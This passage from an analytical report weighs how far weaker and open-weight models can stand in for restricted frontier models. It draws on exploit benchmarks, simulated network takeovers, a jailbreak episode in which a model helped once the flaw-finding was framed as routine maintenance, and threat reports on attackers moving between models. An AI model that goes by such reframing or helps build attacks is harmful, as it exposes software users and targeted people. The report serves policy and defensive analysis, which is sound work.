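| Gained limited control inside V8's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Gained control beyond the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With zero as the baseline, Opus 4.7 has 65% of Mythos Preview's ability at the first stage, 34% at the second and none at the third. As in the ten-step example, whether the attack works depends on the hardest stages, so a test that counted only triggered flaws would wrongly make Opus 4.7 look like a reasonable substitute.

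The eight public models never reached the last stage in the main test, but GPT-5.5 reached it once when it worked inside OpenAI's programming tool. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's total as 21 flaws, not 18, because it adds a variant in which the test software prompted models to keep going. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

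More effort probably wouldn't have let the weaker models catch up. Lee and Brumley found that these models often stalled well before they ran out of turns. When prompted to continue, GPT-5.5 reached the second stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it still never finished an attack. Opus 4.7 cost about $30 per attempt and Mythos Preview about $204, so a user could run Opus 4.7 nearly seven times for the price of one Mythos Preview attempt. Yet Opus 4.7 failed in all 123 attempts, which suggests an average success rate below about 2.5%.

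#### ExploitGym

The gap is narrower in the other benchmark. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models two hours to build an attack on each of 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, starting from an input that triggers the flaw. In the main test, the researchers turned off the software's usual defences and the models' own safeguards.

| Model | Working attacks out of 898 | Share of Mythos Preview's total |
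|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 34% |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 3% |

On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 even beat Mythos Preview 22 to 12. The low score for Opus 4.7, which is newer than Opus 4.6, probably doesn't reflect ability alone, since the model averaged only 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

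The software's defences may explain much of the difference in results between the two benchmarks, which both include V8. With V8's defences off, GPT-5.5 built 27 working attacks and Mythos Preview built 38. With them on, in ExploitBench's main test, GPT-5.5 built none and Mythos Preview built 18. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks also use different flaws, time limits and tools, but it suggests that a weaker model can replace a stronger one much more easily against poorly protected software than against software that defenders have spent years hardening.

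GPT-5.5 was the most capable substitute for Mythos Preview in this test in spring 2026, but it was a closed model, and OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked some of this work for ordinary users. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the table, had no enforceable safeguards, but it was far less capable and built only four attacks.

#### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its main simulation has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never took over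 the network.

Three weeks later, GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports. With so few attempts, 2 and 3 are effectively the same result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's separate set of expert-level tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview.

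These results made many people doubt that Mythos Preview was special. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Some comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and on some benchmarks the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

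AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The results therefore show what models can do once someone has given them access to a small, weakly protected network. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after researchers got it to identify software flaws. Whether weaker models could identify the same flaws became central to the dispute.

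Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about its researchers' report of bypassing the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's intervention was surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic. It was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, although IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source who suggested that the government had asked for its feedback. AISI had also reported progress towards a broad bypass that week, but SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the Commerce Department's alarm to Amazon's findings, citing a Wall Street Journal report.

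On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

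#### What the bypass revealed

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that opened up the stronger model's full cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

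Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws, who said she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read it. Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, explains that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then took several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work that no developer could block without making the model worse at repairing software.

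Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that other commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the findings, and that the government had placed no such restrictions on OpenAI's comparable security service. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

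*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the dispute ended, reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could use a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tested on that case could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model.

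The result is plausible because Amazon's researchers had shown the models code that contained flaws, and AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc had all found that older models can often recognise a flaw when given a small piece of code that contains it. The one demonstration also appears to have been far easier than the attacks in ExploitBench, where Haiku 4.5 triggered only 5 of the 41 flaws and never got beyond triggering them. Anthropic's comparison therefore supports the claim that this bypass provided little that weaker models couldn't, but it doesn't show that they could replace Fable 5's underlying model for finding obscure flaws or building difficult attacks.

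Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because its most advanced products were offline and the comparison supported its case for restoring them. Its account doesn't give the number of attempts, the instructions the weaker models received or the number of false alarms they raised. If the testers told the models what to look for, the comparison would have the same weakness as AISLE's.

Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say that CAISI repeated the comparison with weaker models. CAISI's tests therefore support the claim that Fable 5 is hard to misuse, but not the claim that the bypass revealed nothing a weaker model couldn't provide.

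The comparison also doesn't address the government's broader worry. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a bypass is alarming even if it exposes only harmless output, because the next one might expose capabilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic replied that its filter deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, so that someone who gets slightly past it still reaches nothing dangerous. Testing weaker models can't show whether that margin is wide enough, because that depends on how far past the filter a bypass can get.

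#### The return of Fable 5

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

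The main technical change was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still identify the flaws and that a filter aimed at one known technique does nothing against techniques nobody has found yet. Blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can identify the same flaws, so the user may get much the same answer from the older model unless its own safeguards prevent it.

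## How quickly weaker and open-weight models catch up

In the ExploitGym tests of spring 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was far behind Mythos Preview. By late September, Anthropic was warning that a newer Z.ai model could build complete attacks by itself. A developer that restricts a model therefore needs to know both how large its lead is and how long it will last.

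The lag is the time open-weight models take to match closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. To measure it, researchers usually take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. This measurement doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. Catching up will take longer if that model was an unusually large advance.

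### How researchers estimate the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to match models on a single scale. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by yaroslavvb, uses an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

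Models often haven't all taken the same tests, so some researchers estimate ability from whatever results exist. CAISI borrows a method from school exams that works out how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. A model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The formula applies the same advantage to every task, which can mislead. In ExploitBench, for example, Opus 4.7 came fairly close to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but never completed an attack.

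Other researchers measure the lag using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. An open-weight model's lag is the time since closed models first reached its horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that GLM-5, released in February 2026, is 5.7 months behind closed models.

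### The 2026 estimates

The table combines these figures with estimates from Epoch AI, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's cyber index. Five of the eight rows concern GLM-5.2.

| Ability | Source | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
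|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May | best models since January | – | 4 on average |
| General | CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| General | yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| General | CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| Cybersecurity | CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| Cybersecurity, short tasks | AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
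| Cybersecurity, simulated network attacks | AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Cybersecurity | Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models that were two months old, but CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that developers were unlikely to have trained for.

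The gap also depends on the length of the tasks. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's simulated attacks than on its short tasks, although AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls in a long task lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing.

The gap also depends on whether a model has to succeed once or reliably. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took over UK AISI's 32-step simulated network in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best closed models succeeded in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 65% of the time, about the same as a single attempt by one of the best models. But on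 a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern on another set of long cyber tasks, where Kimi K3 had its first successes within months of the closed models but was less reliable.

Even converting scores into months is uncertain. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on its index, a gap it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart.

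Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, and they don't show the gap steadily narrowing. Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's range for cybersecurity was 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 and has since fallen to 4–7 months, but Barry's more recent figure is at the top of the new range.

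None of the estimates is for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, so an open-weight model has almost caught up on that kind of knowledge. But on Tu's protein test, no open-weight chat model came close even to Opus 4.8. The lag in biology may therefore be very short for textbook knowledge and much longer for some research skills. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but it didn't grade whether the answers were correct.

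### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI has repeatedly found that cyber capability is growing faster than it thought. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

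Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

When growth is faster, the same lag means a larger difference in ability. Suppose an open-weight model is five and a half months behind the best closed models, the middle of AISI's range. If horizons double every eight months, the closed models can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but adds that "the months are denser now".

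A user can also make up for some of the lag by spending more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failures with a larger budget raised this time horizon to 10.5 hours. At the paper's estimated doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table. The advantage disappears if the user of the frontier model spends more too, and AISI found that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. But someone whom the frontier model refuses can't get its help by spending more, so the relevant question for that person is whether a weaker model with a large budget can do the task.

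### How long the restriction on Mythos Preview mattered

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, as The Decoder reports, restricted it to roughly 50 companies. How soon other people could get similar help elsewhere depended on what they wanted to do.

| Ability | Alternative model | Available | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over AISI's simulated network at least once | GPT-5.5, closed and safeguarded | 23 April | 16 |
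| Taking over AISI's simulated network at least once | Kimi K3, open-weight | 27 July, the planned deadline for releasing the weights | 111 |
| Building complete attacks without human help | GLM-5.3, open-weight | by 17 September | at most 163 |

Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 17 September, CAISI was describing it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Later that month, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could build complete attacks autonomously. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

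By this measure, the restriction kept the ability to build complete attacks from the general public for a little over five months. Few people had expected an open-weight model to reach this level so soon. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic had predicted many other companies would get there within six to twelve months. In the same article, published after GLM-5.2 came out, a co-founder of Semgrep said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

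GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview. Barry places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, and six to seven months before its launch was early 2026, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. Fasano and colleagues also work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if people believe its restricted release was worthwhile. If full parity takes seven months, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* assumed in a forecast for US policymakers, the restriction mattered until about November. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the restriction is useful for five to seven months against difficult attacks, and for under four months against takeovers of small, weakly protected networks.

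### What defenders could do in that time

Defenders used the head start mainly to look for flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that the companies in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 of them in critical software. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for the project, says some partners found twice as many serious flaws in a few weeks as they normally would in a year.

A flaw stays useful to attackers until the people running the software install the fix. In a survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed fixes monthly or more often, and in most sectors they did so quarterly or less often. An organisation that updates quarterly has one or two chances to install a fix in 163 days. IAPS also noted that Glasswing appeared to leave out major makers of industrial control equipment, and that most open-source projects lacked the money to search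 for flaws themselves.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Software makers could use a head start to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Organisations could replace equipment that no longer receives fixes, or have AI systems test their networks for weaknesses.

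Some defenders benefit from open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI system accidentally broke into it. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

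### Which older models stay available

A user refused by a frontier model can turn to an older closed model only while its developer keeps offering it. The developer can retire the older model or add stricter safeguards to it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it noted that Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. As long as that was true and Opus 4.6 remained available, anyone could use it for cybersecurity work that Fable 5 refused.

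Retiring Opus 4.6 or adding a filter to it would have been most effective before 16 June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. That model has similar cyber skills and came out just over four months after Opus 4.6. Since then, either step would mostly inconvenience legitimate customers, while a determined attacker could switch to a model that nobody monitors. A developer that wants to limit how much its older models contribute to misuse therefore has only a few months to act, and many customers would want to rely on a model for longer than that.

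The developer of an open-weight model has no such period, because it can't recall the model after release. AISI points out that this permanence is also a benefit of open weights, because users can build on a model without worrying that its provider will change or withdraw it. But it also means people can remove the model's safeguards and keep using it indefinitely.

A model that anyone can download can still be hard to run. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, and many people would have to rent such chips or use a hosting company, which could monitor them or close their accounts. This obstacle doesn't last long either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year or less.

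### Distillation

Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short, because it lets a developer skip some of the work that went into the stronger model. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that some hazardous ability can carry over to the weaker model even when the stronger one has safeguards.

Frontier developers have published little evidence that could be used to calculate how much distillation helps weaker models catch up. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it mentioned large-scale attempts to distil Claude but didn't say how many answers the copiers had collected. The number of attempts wouldn't show how much the resulting models improved.

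Accusations against particular companies are also hard to assess. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, and argues that Kimi K3's weak results at building exploits support the allegations. A distilled model might be weak at this because safeguards on the closed models block most exploit work, so a distiller can't collect many examples of it.

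GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that explanation, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability. It also scored well below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on CAISI's test of exploit development, so if Z.ai did distil those models, GLM-5.2 didn't gain all of their skill. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has shown whether by weeks or by months. If the effect is large, blocking distillation would keep a frontier model's other safeguards useful for longer.

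### Whether a few months are worth having

One view is that a delay of a few months achieves little. A patient attacker can wait, and many defenders install fixes too slowly to benefit. Meanwhile, legitimate users, including maintainers of open-source software who aren't among the chosen partners, go without the best model. Five months is also short compared with the permanent access everyone has to these abilities once an open-weight model catches up.

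AISI, on the other hand, regards the lag as time to prepare. In software, that preparation can last, because a flaw fixed in June is still fixed when GLM-5.3 arrives in September. If developers restrict every new frontier model and the lag stays at six months, attackers who rely on open-weight models will always be about six months behind defenders with access to the frontier. Faster progress makes those six months more valuable, provided that enough defenders have access.

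The second view is more convincing for cybersecurity, but only for software whose users install the fixes. A hospital with equipment it can't update gains five months without attacks of this kind and is then as exposed as before.

A software update can remove a weakness within weeks, but new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take years. A lag of five months would therefore leave little time to prepare, and a restriction would help mainly by preventing harm while it lasted. That could still justify it, since a single biological attack could kill a very large number of people, but the restriction's value would depend heavily on how long the lag is in biology.

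## Recorded misuse that involved more than one model

Capability tests can show whether a weaker model is good enough to replace a frontier model, but not whether malicious users switch. The main evidence on that comes from threat reports, in which developers describe accounts they banned and what the users were trying to do. A case is clear evidence of harmful substitution only if a model refused the user, the user then got the same work from a weaker model, and the result was good enough for their purpose.

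OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025, more of the malicious users OpenAI caught seemed to be using several models. According to Axios' summary of the findings, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), these users typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their schemes with other models.

One of OpenAI's examples was a group it called A2Z, which ran covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI acted against the group in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed a campaign using Claude that OpenAI traced to the same people. They may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's action, or they may have used both services all along. Either way, Claude competed with OpenAI's models and was not obviously weaker.

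A Russian operation called Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had exposed it in 2024. It used ChatGPT to write scripts and what seemed to be prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI reports no refusal, so the operation seems to have used those generators as specialised tools. The videos had a small audience, with the 56 on TikTok averaging 105 likes each. Exposure may have had some effect, because the French government agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. But the operators may have cut back to avoid detection, not because they lacked a tool.

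Two hacking cases in the same report are just as inconclusive. A Chinese-language group used ChatGPT for fraudulent emails and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they did so. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the developer stayed with ChatGPT and got help with code that also has innocent uses. In both cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the hackers abilities beyond what was already public.

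### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the case closest to substitution. In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which now covered five of the six themes in the original request.

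OpenAI then looked for the campaign online. A hashtag named in the progress report had begun to appear on several platforms in late October, alongside cartoons mocking Takaichi. The cartoons don't seem to have come from OpenAI's models, but one account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the campaign probably used another image generator.

The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but nobody has shown that a weaker language model did the planning ChatGPT refused to do. The user claimed that colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and nothing connects those models to the plan against Takaichi. The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. They could have planned the campaign without any model, and much of the plan was already in the request that ChatGPT refused.

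The campaign did very badly. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But this is weak evidence that the refusal hurt the campaign, because the user's unit usually did badly. It reported making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

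The case also does not test tiered safeguards. ChatGPT refused because of what the user wanted, and there is no sign that a less capable OpenAI model would have accepted the request.

### Cases from later in 2026

OpenAI described further influence operations in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a wider range of misuse over nine months. The table lists the cases most relevant to substitution and combination.

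| Operation | Source | Refusal | Other models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns about US data centres and tariffs | OpenAI, June | Some personal attacks on a dissident | None reported | Little or no engagement |
| Fake Russian research institute | OpenAI, August | None reported | Probably machine translation | Mostly small audiences |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic, September | None reported | Probably an image generator, which Claude lacks | No wider audience found |
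| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September | Naming real people as militants | None reported | Daily broadcasts, with anonymous sources instead |
| Mass surveillance system in Mali | Anthropic, September | None reported | Models on local computers | Deployed despite Anthropic's ban |
| Criminals seeking an unreleased Claude model | Anthropic, September | Never gained access | Probably several companies' models | Attacks continued with models already available |

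In none of these cases did investigators see a refused user complete the same task with a weaker model.

The Malian case is the best documented. A consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Claude, the stronger model, mainly contributed software, and the finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted further development but did not shut the system down. The service may have chosen local models simply to keep intercepted communications off a foreign company's computers.

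The criminals in the last row most closely resemble people whom a developer has shut out of its strongest model. They spoke Russian and had previously tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data. They tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, and failed each time. Meanwhile, they ran attacks using credentials stolen from an AI vendor, which gave them access to several companies' models. Their persistence is some evidence that they thought the unreleased model was better than the ones they had. Nobody knows how much more damage they would have done with it.

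Several users kept trying Claude after it refused them. One user, whom Claude had refused to write a report for a Chinese security operation, tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Trying again is usually easier than setting up another model, so inconsistent refusals may help malicious users more than weaker models do.

In the Central African Republic, the operator wanted help naming real people as militants to draw security action against them. Claude refused, and the operator asked for anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people, although the operator could still have added the names by hand.

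The Chinese campaigns in the first row are evidence that malicious users don't always choose the least protected model that meets their needs. The operators had to disguise their location to use ChatGPT, although they could have downloaded Chinese models that no developer would have monitored. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT. The operators may have found it better, or just more familiar.

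#### Weaker Claude models and distillation

Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in the period it covered, December 2025 to August 2026. All the other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about a quarter of that time, so this pattern does not show that its safeguards drove malicious users to weaker models.

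The weaker Claude models were enough for serious crimes. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, partly by comparing findings from different models. According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. Many data thieves can therefore do a lot of harm with stolen passwords and unpatched software, without the abilities that set Mythos Preview apart in ExploitBench.

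Developers have also recorded attempts to transfer their models' capabilities to other models. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven China-based labs of trying this. Anthropic linked the largest attempt to Alibaba and said the company wanted to improve its Qwen models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort, first seen in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

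### Why a weaker model may be enough for propaganda

In a Russian operation described in OpenAI's February report, one user asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since the posts came from the same model and the same request, audience size probably affected views much more than the writing did.

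The most successful influence operation that OpenAI has disrupted also depended heavily on people. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a front organisation whose Latin American staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, and the operation probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

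If the hard part is getting followers and credible fronts, someone refused by a frontier model loses little by writing posts with a weaker one. Writing the posts would then be like one of the ordinary steps in the ten-step example.

### The limits of threat reports as evidence

Each developer sees only what happens on its own service. Ben Nimmo, who leads misuse investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that when people use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how those people use any one model. Anthropic likewise can't follow an influence operation directly once it goes live, and has to rely on public sources and other companies. It found one Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI, which had seen related activity on its own service.

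Use of open-weight models is even harder to detect. If a refused user downloads a model and runs it at home, the frontier developer sees only the refusal, as it would if the user had given up. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back to have a report edited. A more careful user who switched models would probably never appear in a threat report, so the small number of documented substitutions doesn't show that substitution is rare.

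Developers also choose which cases to publish, and they have some interest in the impression those cases give, because a published refusal is good publicity for their safeguards. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. It has separately compiled 13,873 observations of malicious activity, but these can't be used to calculate what share of refused users switch to another model, because the total would have to include people who left no further trace.

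Users' accounts of their own work can be misleading. CNA reports that the operators in the Latin American case asked OpenAI's models to help find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The progress report on Takaichi is more believable because OpenAI found a matching hashtag, but the claims about DeepSeek and Qwen have no such support. Users may not even know which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

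The hardest question to answer from a case is what would have happened if the frontier model had not refused. Uplift trials can compare similar people given different tools, but a real campaign happens only once. If it fails, the refusal may have weakened it, or it may have failed anyway. If it succeeds, the frontier model's help might still have made it more successful.

### Biological and chemical weapons

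The multi-model cases described here concern influence operations, surveillance, fraud and hacking. None involves someone using a weaker model to continue work on a biological or chemical weapon after a frontier model refused.

Anthropic's September report includes biological misuse among its seven areas of harm, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) confirms that the company shut down attempts to misuse Claude for biological research. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from distillation, so those attempts must have involved weaker Claude models. The users may not have tried Fable first, since it wasn't available for most of the period.

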